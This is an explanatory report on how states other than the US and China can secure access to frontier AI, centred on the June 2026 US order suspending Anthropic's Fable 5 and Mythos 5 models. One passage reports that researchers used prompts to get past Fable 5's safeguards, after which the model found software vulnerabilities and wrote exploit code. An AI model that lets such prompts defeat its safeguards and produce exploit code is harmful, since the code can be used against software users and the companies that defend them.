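# AI middle powers: how states other than the US and China can secure access and influence

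## Which countries count as AI middle powers, and what they depend on

In AI governance, an AI middle power is a state other than the United States and China that does not lead in frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) but has substantial economic, industrial or diplomatic weight. The usual examples are the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Canada, India and the United Arab Emirates. American companies make the best frontier models, and Chinese developers are some months behind. The United States and China also hold most of the world's compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models.

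Governments outside the US and China expect AI to matter for growth and security, but they would have to buy, borrow or copy most of what it runs on. Analysts have proposed that they bargain with scarce inputs, import models and concentrate on using them, build models together, regulate, or convene summits. The merit of each proposal depends on which countries have enough weight to try it and what a foreign government can take away from them.

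### Defining the term

Anton Leicht, whose newsletter *Threading the Needle* covers AI and geopolitics, has done the most to develop the concept, and his definition has changed. In early 2025 he applied the term to most advanced economies other than the US and China, including Germany, France, India, Japan and South Korea. That July, *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, 2025) added the condition that a country must have some route to a niche or source of leverage in a world that the great AI powers dominate. Leicht offered the G20 without the US and China as a shorthand. By February 2026 he was describing middle powers as countries that do no frontier development but have enough capacity to matter abroad.

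These versions pick out different countries. India is on Leicht's first list, although the International Monetary Fund does not class it as an advanced economy. The G20 shorthand includes India but also Russia, and it leaves out Taiwan, Singapore, Israel and the Netherlands (which is not a member in its own right), all of which Leicht had cited for their strengths in the chip supply chain or in data. The February 2026 wording handles these cases best, because a country's standing with Washington or Beijing comes from what it can supply, buy or refuse, and income per head and G20 membership don't measure that very well.

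International relations scholars have argued about the meaning of "middle power" for much longer. Canadian and Australian diplomats used the phrase in the 1940s to claim a larger say in the new United Nations than small states would get. Some scholars have since ranked states by population, output and armed forces, and applied the term to those just below the great powers. Others define middle powers by their conduct, such as building coalitions, mediating, and working through international institutions. The AI term is based on rank rather than conduct. Japan and Germany are near the top of most economic rankings, but they count as AI middle powers because of what they lack in the AI industry.

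The rival label "AI bridge powers" again describes countries partly by how they act, since a bridge connects two sides. It suits proposals for joint projects among these states or for mediation between the US and China. It is less suited to a country that only wants reliable access to American models, and most of these countries want at least that.

### Hard cases

The United Kingdom is a middle power, despite its expertise and influence in AI. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but an American company, Alphabet, owns it. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is one of the strongest public bodies that test advanced models, but testing a model gives it no right to use that model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) names AISI among the bodies that helped the American developer attack the safeguards of its model Fable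 5 in the weeks before release. When the US government restricted the model three days after its release, it did not exempt British nationals.

The United Arab Emirates has the money and energy to build data centres on a scale that few European states can match, but it fills them with American-designed chips, and the US Commerce Department decides how many it may have. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, which makes it more important to the AI industry than any other country of its size. But few governments recognise it as a state, and it relies on the US for its defence, so it would find it hard to use its chip industry as leverage against Washington.

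India's claim to be an AI middle power rests largely on its size. It has a huge market and some industrial capacity, and it usually maintains workable relations with several great powers at once. Leicht thought in early 2025 that a consumer market could give developers a reason to keep serving a country, but only if AI companies earned their profits mainly from consumers and AI-driven growth in their home countries stayed modest enough to make foreign markets worth pursuing. If their most important customers turn out to be businesses in a few rich industries, India's large number of consumers will matter less.

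The same doubt applies to the European Union, which is not a state. Leicht observed that the size of the European economy had long compelled technology companies to accept the EU's rules, but that this had recently begun to fail. The EU acts as one body when it regulates its market or negotiates on trade, but its most valuable industrial assets, such as the Dutch machines that print advanced chips, come from individual member states whose governments have their own interests. It therefore makes sense to count the EU as a middle power on regulation and trade, and to consider its members separately on most other issues.

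### Chips, model weights and model access

Leicht argued in July 2025 that every strategy open to a middle power needs compute, model weights, and access to advanced AI systems over the internet, and that middle powers control none of these. The second claim is too strong for Taiwan and the Netherlands, which control parts of the chip supply chain, but about right for almost all other middle powers.

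One estimate from November 2025 gave the US about 75% of the world's AI compute, China about 15% and the EU about 5%, leaving roughly 5% for all other countries. Companies are adding data centres so fast that the exact figures soon go out of date, but the ranking has held. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment article (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil 2026), still found the US and China holding a large share of computing power, top researchers and investment in October 2026. National shares also overstate some countries' position, because a data centre in the Gulf full of American chips needs American permission to expand. If the US withdraws that permission, the installed chips will keep working, but the owner won't be able to replace them or add more.

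Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights, the model's design and enough compute can run the model. Some developers publish their weights. Nobody can recall an open-weight model from people who have downloaded it, but the developer can still keep its next model closed. Leicht also warned that newer systems, which use more computation on each answer, need a lot of infrastructure even when the weights are free.

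Most users never hold a model's weights. They send requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), and the provider can cut off access within minutes. For a long time, American export law did not seem to restrict this service. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department's export-control bureau took the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of model weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it. In May 2026, an official in Paris or Seoul could reasonably have concluded that access to models, unlike access to chips, depended on paying for it rather than on American foreign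 policy.

### The withdrawal of Mythos and Fable in June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, so that they could repair their own systems before attackers had similar tools. On 2 June it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries, and required each organisation to meet its security requirements first (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a *Financial Times* list of fourteen countries: Japan, South Korea, India, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and eight European countries, including France, Germany and the Netherlands. The list covers most of the countries in the middle-power debate.

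A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a newer model to the general public as Fable 5, with strong safeguards, and to a small number of Glasswing partners as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government then learned that Amazon researchers had used prompts to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and that the model had then identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June Anthropic received an export-control order from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and disabled both models for all customers worldwide.

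Later accounts differ on who lost access under the order. Winter-Levy and co-authors describe a government cutting off foreign access, while American users remember losing the models too. Lutnick's letter settles what the order legally covered. Karen Freifeld of Reuters, who saw a copy, reported that it suspended exports to destinations worldwide and to all foreign nationals, wherever they were. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter required a licence both for sending the models out of the United States and for a "deemed export", the release of controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil. A user in Toronto needed a licence, as did a Canadian engineer in Seattle without US residency, but a US citizen in Seattle did not.

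Lutnick's order restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's models. It took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, including users in the US.

In June 2026 the order gave allies no special standing. Its licence requirement applied to every foreign person, regardless of country, even though one of the regulations that Lutnick cited deals with military-intelligence users in a set of countries that includes China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers called that reach unprecedented. Membership of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, brought no exemption. Leicht had warned in early 2025 that some American policy writers were already questioning whether to share advanced AI even within that alliance.

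Foreign governments cannot take the quick return of Fable 5 as a sign of foreign influence, because American businesses had lost it too and had their own reasons to want it back. A company with nationality checks in place could obey the next such order by cutting off only foreigners, with far less political backlash in Washington. Such checks may be coming, since Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to consider mapping which users had access to the two models and which were foreign nationals.

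Middle powers also lost only some of their access to Anthropic's models. Lutnick's letter named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but not Mythos Preview, which organisations in more than fifteen countries had been expecting. Anthropic kept its older models running for everybody, and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so nobody had had time to build much on it. The clearest foreign loser was ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* reported that ENISA lost its invitation to join Glasswing, while two American companies, Cisco and Dragos, kept using the preview. Anthropic did not explain how it decided such cases, so its caution may have hurt ENISA as much as the order's wording did.

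Access returned in stages, starting with US organisations. In a second letter on 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick allowed a list of approved entities, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5. He kept Fable 5 restricted and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic described the approved entities as a set of US organisations. The German government therefore still could not use Mythos 5, even though a German employee of an approved organisation could.

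On the same day, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners, 20 according to a Bloomberg figure cited in The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*. According to the Carnegie article, the US government barred a public release. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had limited the launch at the government's request, planned a general release within weeks, and did not want such a process to become the default. This restriction also applied to both American and foreign customers, and the government later lifted it.

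The Commerce Department removed its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, nineteen days after the order. Anthropic was then still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 access to its other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad.

The US government kept the power it had used to issue the order. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's authority, and Mayer Brown noted that Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access explicitly under export control. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order had gone through no interagency review and had needed none. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing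 System*, the administration then reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for new frontier models in early August and declined to publish it. As a result, foreign governments cannot read the rules that now influence when they get a model.

### When the leader has reason to withhold

Whether the events of June happen again depends partly on what the US government wants from its lead in AI. Leicht's July 2025 essay centres on that uncertainty. If the government sees AI as a weapon, it will guard its best models and share them only with countries it trusts. Middle powers then have to choose a patron, make cutting them off too damaging for that patron, and show that they can protect data centres and model weights from theft. If the government sees AI as a commodity like oil, it will want customers, and a middle power will mainly need enough revenue to keep buying. Leicht also described a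 hybrid in which the seller attaches conditions to its exports to build alliances.

He thought the hardest case for middle powers would be one in which the US restricts access to its models while China, about six months behind, offers its own cheaply or for free. A country that accepted China's offer would save money, but might later discover that its security depended on the restricted American capabilities. He thought which of these scenarios occurs would depend on how useful AI proves for military purposes, how far the best models are ahead of their followers, and how scarce American-controlled chips remain.

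Winter-Levy and co-authors define four scenarios by the speed of progress at the frontier and the size of the frontier premium, their name for the gap between the best systems and open-weight or other cheap alternatives. In "Chokepoint World," progress is fast and the premium is large. A few companies hold systems that others cannot easily copy, the US keeps its lead in chips, and Washington has both the motive and the means to ration access. For some countries, the best option in this scenario may be a position in the supply chain that makes the US reluctant to cut them off.

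The names of the other scenarios suggest which combination of progress and premium each describes. "Tiered Access" fits slower progress with a large premium, where the leader can sort its customers into classes. "Transform or Die" fits fast progress with a small premium, since everyone can get strong models and the danger is failing to reorganise around them. "Adopt for Advantage" fits slow progress with a small premium, where the gains go to whoever uses ordinary tools well. According to the paper, the two variables are not fully independent, and the world may move from one scenario to another.

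Leicht's contrast between weapon and oil describes whether a great power intends to guard AI or sell it, and the Carnegie matrix describes the technical conditions under which each intention makes sense. Guarding is worthwhile if the premium is large, but there is little to do except sell if it is small. The speed of progress determines how much a country loses each month it lacks the best model.

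The Carnegie paper describes June 2026 as an early sign of Chokepoint World, but the details only partly fit. When Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, several weaker ones found them too, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If the result is right, the frontier premium was close to zero on the task that prompted the order, and Lutnick restricted the model anyway. Middle powers therefore have to watch both the premium's real size and what American officials believe about it.

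Mythos-class models had a lead in finding and exploiting software flaws more generally, but on 2 June Anthropic forecast that many other developers would have models of that class within six to twelve months. It added that some might release them without safeguards. A country outside Glasswing would then get such tools at about the same time as its attackers, with no head start on repairs.

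## What middle powers can bargain with

Middle powers rely on the US for chips and models, but the US relies on some of them for chipmaking machines, memory and industrial goods. In early 2025 Leicht proposed that they trade on this. His strategy depends on four premises:

1. AI's economic and military gains need physical inputs and industrial capacity.
2. Middle powers have some of these inputs, and the US cannot replace them quickly.
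3. Their governments can credibly offer the inputs or withhold them.
4. The US government responds to such offers and threats.

If all four hold, a middle power can bargain for dependable access to frontier AI. The first is the most plausible, and the last is the weakest.

### Industry as the thing AI multiplies

Leicht describes AI as a force multiplier. A better model makes existing factories, laboratories and armies more productive, so the total gain depends on both the model and the capacity it is applied to. While the great powers compete to build better models, an ally can increase the gain by contributing industrial, scientific or military capacity.

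Allied factories might matter to Washington because they would reduce the lead it needs in AI. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that China has twice the industrial capacity of the US. To match China's output, the US would need AI that multiplies output by twice as much as Chinese AI does. If allies add half as much capacity as the US has at home, the required advantage falls from 2 to about 1.3. Allied factories would matter much less if the leading AI system could win a conflict through software alone, for example by taking over an enemy's infrastructure, but Leicht thinks that may not be feasible.

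In this argument, a bottleneck is any scarce input or capacity that limits what AI can achieve in the economy. Leicht's examples include manufacturing in Germany and Japan, robotics in South Korea and Japan, and industrial data in Israel and Singapore. In a June 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he described a robot factory connected to a frontier model. The model generates a modified design for a component, the factory makes the component, and sensors record how well it works. The model then uses those readings to generate the next design. Leicht thinks such a factory may be almost as hard to build as the model. He wants governments to help manufacturers install the sensors, train workers who can change a production line quickly, and remove rules that stop firms sharing data with American developers. He then wants governments to negotiate early, because he expects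 the terms to get worse as AI becomes more important.

One objection is that AI will erode these niches by improving American and Chinese factories too. Leicht replies with comparative advantage: even if American AI could do everything better, the US would gain by using it where it is most valuable and buying the rest from allies. That is a good reason to expect trade to continue, but weak evidence of bargaining power, because a country can profit from buying German machine tools and still manage without them. Leicht concedes in the interview that the US would suffer far less from cutting off a middle power than the middle power would.

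Brookings notes that China is already strong in robotics and industrial automation, so German and Japanese firms cannot count on being the cheapest suppliers. China's strength may still help them bargain with Washington, because the US will not want to depend on Chinese factories while competing with China.

Middle powers could also sell their bottlenecks before understanding how much these are worth. Leicht expects Prometheus, Jeff Bezos's new company, for example, to buy industrial firms now and reorganise them around stronger AI later. An owner might accept a few billion dollars for a firm that today's economy values at a few hundred million. Leicht therefore wants governments to screen foreign takeovers. This would keep the factories under local ownership, but it would also deprive some manufacturers of the investment they need to modernise.

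### Chokepoints and retaliation

A chokepoint is a supply-chain input that very few suppliers can provide and could withhold. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and Japanese companies dominate several kinds of chipmaking equipment.

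Governments can offer access to a chokepoint or threaten to withhold it, but they can use ordinary industrial capacity mainly as an offer. The Dutch government, for example, can refuse ASML an export licence for a lithography machine. The German government could hardly forbid thousands of manufacturers to sell to Americans, and its own economy would suffer first if it did.

Even a Dutch threat to withhold ASML's machines has practical limits. ASML's largest customers include chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, so an embargo aimed at the US would hit other middle powers too. Machines already in factories would keep running for some time. ASML also makes the light source for its most advanced machines in San Diego. South Korea's position in memory is strong, but the American company Micron also makes high-bandwidth memory.

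*The Future's Not Set*, by the blogger guywj, calls ASML Europe's most rigorous test of chokepoint leverage. In negotiations over export controls, ASML gave the Netherlands almost no leverage and attracted more American pressure. guywj attributes this to escalation dominance, meaning that the US can always raise the stakes by moving the dispute to security, finance or trade. But the case only shows that a chokepoint did not protect the Netherlands from American demands to restrict sales to China. No middle power has tried withholding supplies from the US itself, so it is unknown what would happen if several countries did so together.

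According to the Hungarian Institute of International Affairs, China restricted exports of rare earths, the metals used in high-performance magnets, in April and October 2025 and forced Washington to compromise on tariffs. The US produced only about 11.5% of the world's supply. The Trump administration therefore responds to economic pressure, at least from a rival that can absorb retaliation. Unlike China, the Netherlands and South Korea rely on the US for their defence.

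Leicht writes that the US could retaliate against middle powers that defied it over AI, for example with unrelated tariffs, an end to intelligence sharing, or pressure on European security through Ukraine. He has no answer specific to AI, and says these countries need more power in general. The US could also buy off allies one at a time. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) imagines it offering Britain large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls, and doubts that Britain would refuse.

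Allied governments have some leverage because the US needs their help to enforce its chip controls on China. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that to keep allies cooperating, the US must offset the uneven costs that the controls impose on their economies. An ally could ask for model access as part of that compensation. This would be less provocative than an embargo on American companies, though an ally that stopped enforcing the controls would still risk retaliation.

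Leicht makes his largest concession in *The Moonshot*, written just after the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models. He argues that no ally can truly rely on American frontier AI, because "no interdependence and rational economic incentive truly binds this sort of administration." If he is right, the fourth premise is no basis for guaranteed access.

In the same essay, he still called leverage and access deals the best route to a good outcome. In the interview a few days later, he said that an ally might need only a marginal incentive to get someone in the room to argue against cutting it off. This is a much more modest claim than the one he made in 2025. On this view, leverage improves an ally's odds in each dispute, but the ally still has to plan for losing some.

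### Pax Silica

Part of the US government already wants to trade on these terms. In December 2025 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, announced Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply chain for AI. In *Forging a Pax Silica*, Leicht writes that allies would take part in American software and AI infrastructure, and in return the US would get access to their chip manufacturing, critical minerals and advanced production. He welcomed this exchange because he thought mutual need would survive changes of government better than shared values had.

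Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Britain and Australia were among the early signatories. In a speech published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Helberg said that Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had recently joined and that he expected India to join the following month.

The benefits to members are less clear. CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic relations, found the criteria for joining unclear and the commitments vague. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that the initiative creates a hierarchy within the American-led system. An article on the website of WITA, a Washington trade-policy association, describes the initiative as an attempt to reorganise technology around chokepoints that the US controls. If that reading is right, members may strengthen the American position more than their own.

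Leicht thought the hardest part would be convincing allies to trust American commitments. He also warned that the US wants to make the same goods at home. Reed (2026), who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, said the US has an incentive to re-industrialise and cut its allies out. An ally that expects American demand to collapse in ten years has little reason to build more factories now. Close cooperation could make the problem worse. If ASML helped the US manufacture the company's most advanced machines, the Netherlands would be giving up its advantage. European machine makers have already seen Chinese customers learn to make what they once imported. Suppliers of raw materials have less to fear, since the US cannot move another country's mineral deposits.

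Rebuilding an industry takes years, so a middle power could still use its position in the meantime, as long as it gets something durable in return.

### Trading data centres for access

Leicht favours a compute-for-access deal, in which a country hosts data centres for an AI company in return for guaranteed access to its models. The guarantee would be access parity, meaning that the host country's market gets the same models as the US commercial market. If Anthropic released a model to American businesses, businesses in a country that hosted an Anthropic data centre would get it too.

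AI companies might bargain with countries that offer computing capacity, because capacity limits how many customers they can serve. *Cut Off*, a May 2026 essay by Leicht, contrasts this with ordinary software, which costs little to supply to one more user. Each additional user of a frontier model takes up chips, so a country has little influence if it only offers to buy access, and more if it brings new capacity. In June 2026, according to *The Moonshot*, Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month to rent a single computing cluster from xAI, a rival developer.

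He thinks a credible offer is about a gigawatt of capacity, built in one to two years. He estimates that a much larger project, with about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips and five to six gigawatts of power, would cost $275–300 billion. That works out to 500,000 to 600,000 chips and roughly $50 billion per gigawatt. The American companies would pay most of the cost, and the host would contribute land, fast permits and electricity, perhaps at a subsidised price.

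The electricity also helps to enforce the deal. If the company withdrew access, the host could cut the power and leave it with an idle data centre. If the US government ordered the company to withdraw access, it would have a strong reason to lobby for an exemption, and Nvidia and other suppliers with money in the project might join it. Leicht therefore prefers contracts with AI companies to agreements with the US government, which can reopen them over any unrelated dispute.

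Few middle powers can make this offer yet. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appeared to have less computing power than one cluster that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known concentrations of AI chips. A country that needs four years to build a data centre would finish too late to relieve today's shortage.

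The existing deals are not encouraging either. In May 2025 the US and the UAE agreed on a campus. *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025) puts its capacity at five gigawatts, several times what Leicht thinks a country needs to offer. But the UAE first had to persuade the US to let it import the chips. Leicht thinks this used up its bargaining power and left it unable to ask for guaranteed access to models as well.

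Stargate Norway began as an OpenAI project and, by Leicht's account, had the beginnings of an access arrangement. But the parties negotiated it before access seemed urgent, and OpenAI later withdrew from part of the project, leaving Microsoft to continue construction. Future hosts would need a contract that still binds the model developer if another company takes over construction.

Leicht once presented the UK–US Technology Prosperity Deal as a model for middle powers. In December 2025 the US reportedly halted its side of the deal while it sought concessions on unrelated matters, including British food safety standards. OpenAI then pulled back from its planned British data centre, citing copyright rules and energy prices. The US halt supports Leicht's preference for dealing with companies over governments, but OpenAI's withdrawal shows that companies can be unreliable too.

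In the interview on 19 June 2026, Leicht said that no existing deal framework included guaranteed access, though he expected future ones to. Governments have since signed other kinds of agreement with AI companies, such as the memorandum Anthropic and Singapore signed in October, which concerns safety and the evaluation of models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*). There is still no known example of the guaranteed access Leicht proposed, but contracts for data centres are usually confidential, so one could contain such a clause without the public knowing.

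### Would the June order have overridden a deal?

Leicht called the order against Fable 5 a red herring. Nobody could use the model, so Britain had no less access than the US, and the order would not have breached a parity clause. He designed parity for cases where the US government lets American businesses buy a model but blocks foreign ones. He argued that the security concerns could not be very serious then, since the government would be letting almost any American firm use the model. He also thought companies would have a good chance of winning an exemption for allies.

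The order is a problem for this reply because it required licences only for foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, the order would have produced the unequal access that Leicht thought security reasons would rarely cause. A contract could not have obliged Anthropic to break American law. The host country could have cut the power or waited for Anthropic's lobbying to work.

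Lobbying might have some effect. Willison (2026) quotes Dean Ball, an American AI policy writer, who points out that the companies building US data centres assume they will have a worldwide market, and that nobody is building $100 billion data centres to serve 100 approved companies. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that more than 100 American and allied cybersecurity experts called for an end to the restrictions within a week. The government lifted its controls soon afterwards, but Anthropic had also strengthened the model's safeguards, so it is hard to say how much the pressure mattered.

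Leicht accepts that a parity clause would help less with models that companies give only to selected users, such as Mythos 5. He thinks a country's firms would have to meet security standards to get these models, and that the standards would probably be set by the US government and would cover ties to China. Reed mentioned a *Wired* report that the June order was partly a response to Anthropic giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that the administration accused of links to China.

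The companies may also be losing the right to choose these users. In July CNBC reported that the Trump administration had begun to dictate which organisations could have the newest models, although a White House official denied that it approved releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). If the government decides who gets access, an AI company can't promise it to a host country.

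Washington could also allow exports but weaken the exported systems. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) warns that different countries may receive different versions of the same American systems. A useful parity clause would therefore need to cover a model's capabilities and release date as well as its name.

### Pooling chokepoints

After the June order, guywj proposed that middle powers combine their assets in one negotiation with the US. The plan builds on a sketch by Judith Dada in *The Economist*, which included Dutch lithography, South Korean memory, Japanese chip equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data, and British talent and security expertise. A coalition with these assets would be harder to punish than the Netherlands alone. It would also cost far less than building a frontier model together, and if bargaining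 failed, its members could use the same organisation for that larger project.

The US could still get members to leave one by one, as guywj admits. The coalition's low cost may even make this easier, since a country that quit would lose very little. Leicht's joint model project would instead require members to pay in advance and forfeit the money if they left. An embargo would also cost some members more than others, since ASML and the South Korean memory makers would lose large sales while other countries gave up almost nothing. A serious coalition would probably need a fund to compensate these companies.

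So far there is little sign of one. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reported that politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands responded to the order by calling for AI sovereignty. Before NATO's July summit in Ankara, Stanciuc's *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026) said the dispute over access would be confined to informal talks.

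### Using leverage to bind powerful AI

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published a more radical plan in May 2026. He expects American companies to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and fears that the US could then dominate every other country.

In the first stage of Davidson's plan, middle powers preserve as much economic and military leverage as they can. They host data centres, adopt AI widely so that AI companies would lose more by cutting them off, and invest in those companies in return for access guarantees. They also build factories and robots. He thinks access to AI might be enough to keep them relevant indefinitely, provided AI companies capture only a small share of the gains and most of the factories, skills and other things AI needs are outside the US.

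Davidson's backup plan is for middle powers to threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if the US refuses them access. Later they might demand kill switches, so that they could disable American data centres if the US broke its promises. Davidson admits that the threat to supply China is far outside what governments now consider acceptable. Countries that rely on American protection would also find it hard to make such threats believable.

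In the second stage, middle powers use their remaining leverage to demand that superintelligence be designed to refuse to help the US or China overpower them. The US could still grow richer than everyone else, but it could not use the system to attack other countries or take away their sovereignty.

Davidson himself gives the main objection, which is that the promise would be binding only if the US could not retrain the system, switch it off or build a stronger one without the restriction. That would mean permanently giving up military and political power to an AI. Other countries could not verify the promise just by inspecting how the company trained the system, because they would also need to know whether the US could ever defeat the system, which Davidson compares to predicting who would win a civil war. Middle powers would also be asking for the largest concession when they had the least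 to offer, so he wants them to start now with smaller demands, such as disclosure of the rules that the US government's AI systems follow.

### Balancing between Washington and Beijing

India has a milder version of the China option. According to an analysis published by LexisNexis, India was preparing to join Pax Silica while reportedly considering looser limits on Chinese investment, after years of tension over border clashes. It wanted security ties with the West and the economic benefits of trade with China. India can pursue both more easily than Japan or South Korea because it has no defence treaty with the US to put at risk. Its large market also gives the US and China a reason to compete for it.

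Other middle powers can get some of the benefit without an agreement with Beijing. ORF Middle East notes that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released two open-weight V4 models on 24 April 2026, the same month Anthropic limited access to Mythos. A government that can run such models has less to lose from an American cut-off, so it can bargain a little harder. But DeepSeek offers them to everyone and has no obligation to publish the next version. The models are also of limited help against a threat to withhold capabilities that only the best American models have.

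## Importing AI, following the frontier, or building a frontier model

Even a country that bargains well for access relies on models that someone else can withdraw. Many governments therefore want sovereign AI, meaning AI that a state can develop, run or control without another state's permission. Politicians use the term for three goals with very different costs. The cheapest is controlling imported models through contracts, local data centres and the freedom to switch suppliers. Building a fast follower, meaning a developer that aims to stay a fixed few months behind the frontier, costs more. Building a domestic frontier model costs far more than either.

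Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) uses a definition broad enough to cover importing AI, following the frontier and building a frontier model: the ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with national interests. It recommends four approaches. A country can specialise in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has with lithography. It can align with a superpower, as the United Arab Emirates has with the US. It can share costs with other states, as EU members do with supercomputers. Or it can hedge by combining suppliers, as Japan does by using American cloud services alongside its own Japanese-language models. An aligned country relies on one superpower staying willing to supply it. A hedging country needs engineers who can make rival systems work together, and it may arouse suspicion in every country it buys from. None of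 the four approaches requires building a frontier model, because Chatham House thinks no middle power can match American and Chinese spending.

### Importing models and using them well

Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that middle powers need the best models but should buy them rather than build them. Their firms will compete with rivals that have such models, their officials will face a flood of AI-written filings and legal challenges, and their security services will face attackers with near-frontier tools. But middle powers lack the chips, energy and capital to build frontier models, and even their most ambitious projects would at best match the capacity the US had a year earlier.

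He considers the usual ways of buying AI too fragile. Subscriptions and API contracts leave developers free to change their prices and products, and open-weight models are usually a generation old. He wants governments to sign national framework agreements with developers, covering the state's own use and setting conditions for contracts with private firms. These agreements should deal with three risks:

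- **Overcharging.** A supplier may raise prices or stop offering its best model. Buyers can protect themselves by building software that works with several suppliers' models.
- **Rationing.** A supplier that is short of chips may serve other customers first. Nobody can stockpile AI, so a country should buy from data centres in several places and build some at home.
- **A complete cut-off.** No contract removes this risk. Leicht suggests secure domestic data centres for national security work, and a fast follower such as France's Mistral as a joint European fallback.

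Access to AI models is only useful to a country that can put them to work. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers can still compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. But good adoption would not solve another problem described in the summary published by the Foundation for American Innovation. AI may move income from workers to owners of capital, and from countries that import models to those that build them, so importers would have to support more people from a smaller tax base.

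The best evidence for concentrating on adoption comes from older technology. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, note that the US spent $27 billion on digitising hospital records under a 2009 law, and that more than a decade later doctors spent about half their day filling them in. They expect similar trouble with AI. A tax office can already use a model to flag suspected fraud, but officials must justify each decision in law and defend it on appeal, so a better model would add little. This argument is convincing for a tax office in 2026, but it will be less so if AI agents take over more of the checking and drafting, because more of the work would then depend on the quality of the model. An office that has reorganised around an imported model will also suffer more if it loses that model.

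### The argument for building

In *The Moonshot*, written days after the June 2026 order, Leicht considers what would follow if the best models gave their owners a decisive economic and military advantage and no ally could rely on the US to supply those models. A country in that position would need its own frontier model, however much it cost.

The second assumption looked strong that week, but the first is less certain. Leicht gave a reason to doubt it in his interview with 80,000 Hours. If an American firm discovers a better material a few months before a European one, but each needs two years to get a product off the production line, the lead may hardly matter. He thinks it would matter more once factories were heavily automated, because the firm with the better model would start each round of design and testing earlier and its lead would compound. guywj also doubts the assumption, because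 AI may split into specialised models and hardware, which would make a huge investment in one general frontier model a costly mistake.

Leicht had argued against such projects before. He expects some readers to treat the essay as a plan and others to treat it as proof that no plan could work. In the interview he still preferred integration with the US, but said he would change his mind if governments became willing to pay for the alternative and the US either blocked compute-for-access deals or stopped chips from reaching allied data centres.

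Leicht's plan starts with the EU, Canada and Australia; Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later. Members would commit most of the money and other resources at the start, with no right to take them back. They would set up a company organised like an American AI developer, and each government would appoint a senior official to deal with it, to keep ministries from slowing the research. The company would hire heavily from American developers, partly because their staff know unpublished techniques. He expects a first model, a few months behind the frontier, within months of the first data centres opening. A frontier model might follow within two years of the launch.

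### The $500 billion estimate

Leicht puts the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Cost ($bn) | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|
| Company buyouts | 25 | Teams, data and technology from firms such as Mistral and Cohere |
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 | About 3 million Blackwell-class chips, drawing 5–6 gigawatts |
| Energy | 13 | Running costs ($3bn), grid improvements and power plants ($10bn) |
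| Rented compute | 25 | Supercomputers and rented chips until the new data centres open |
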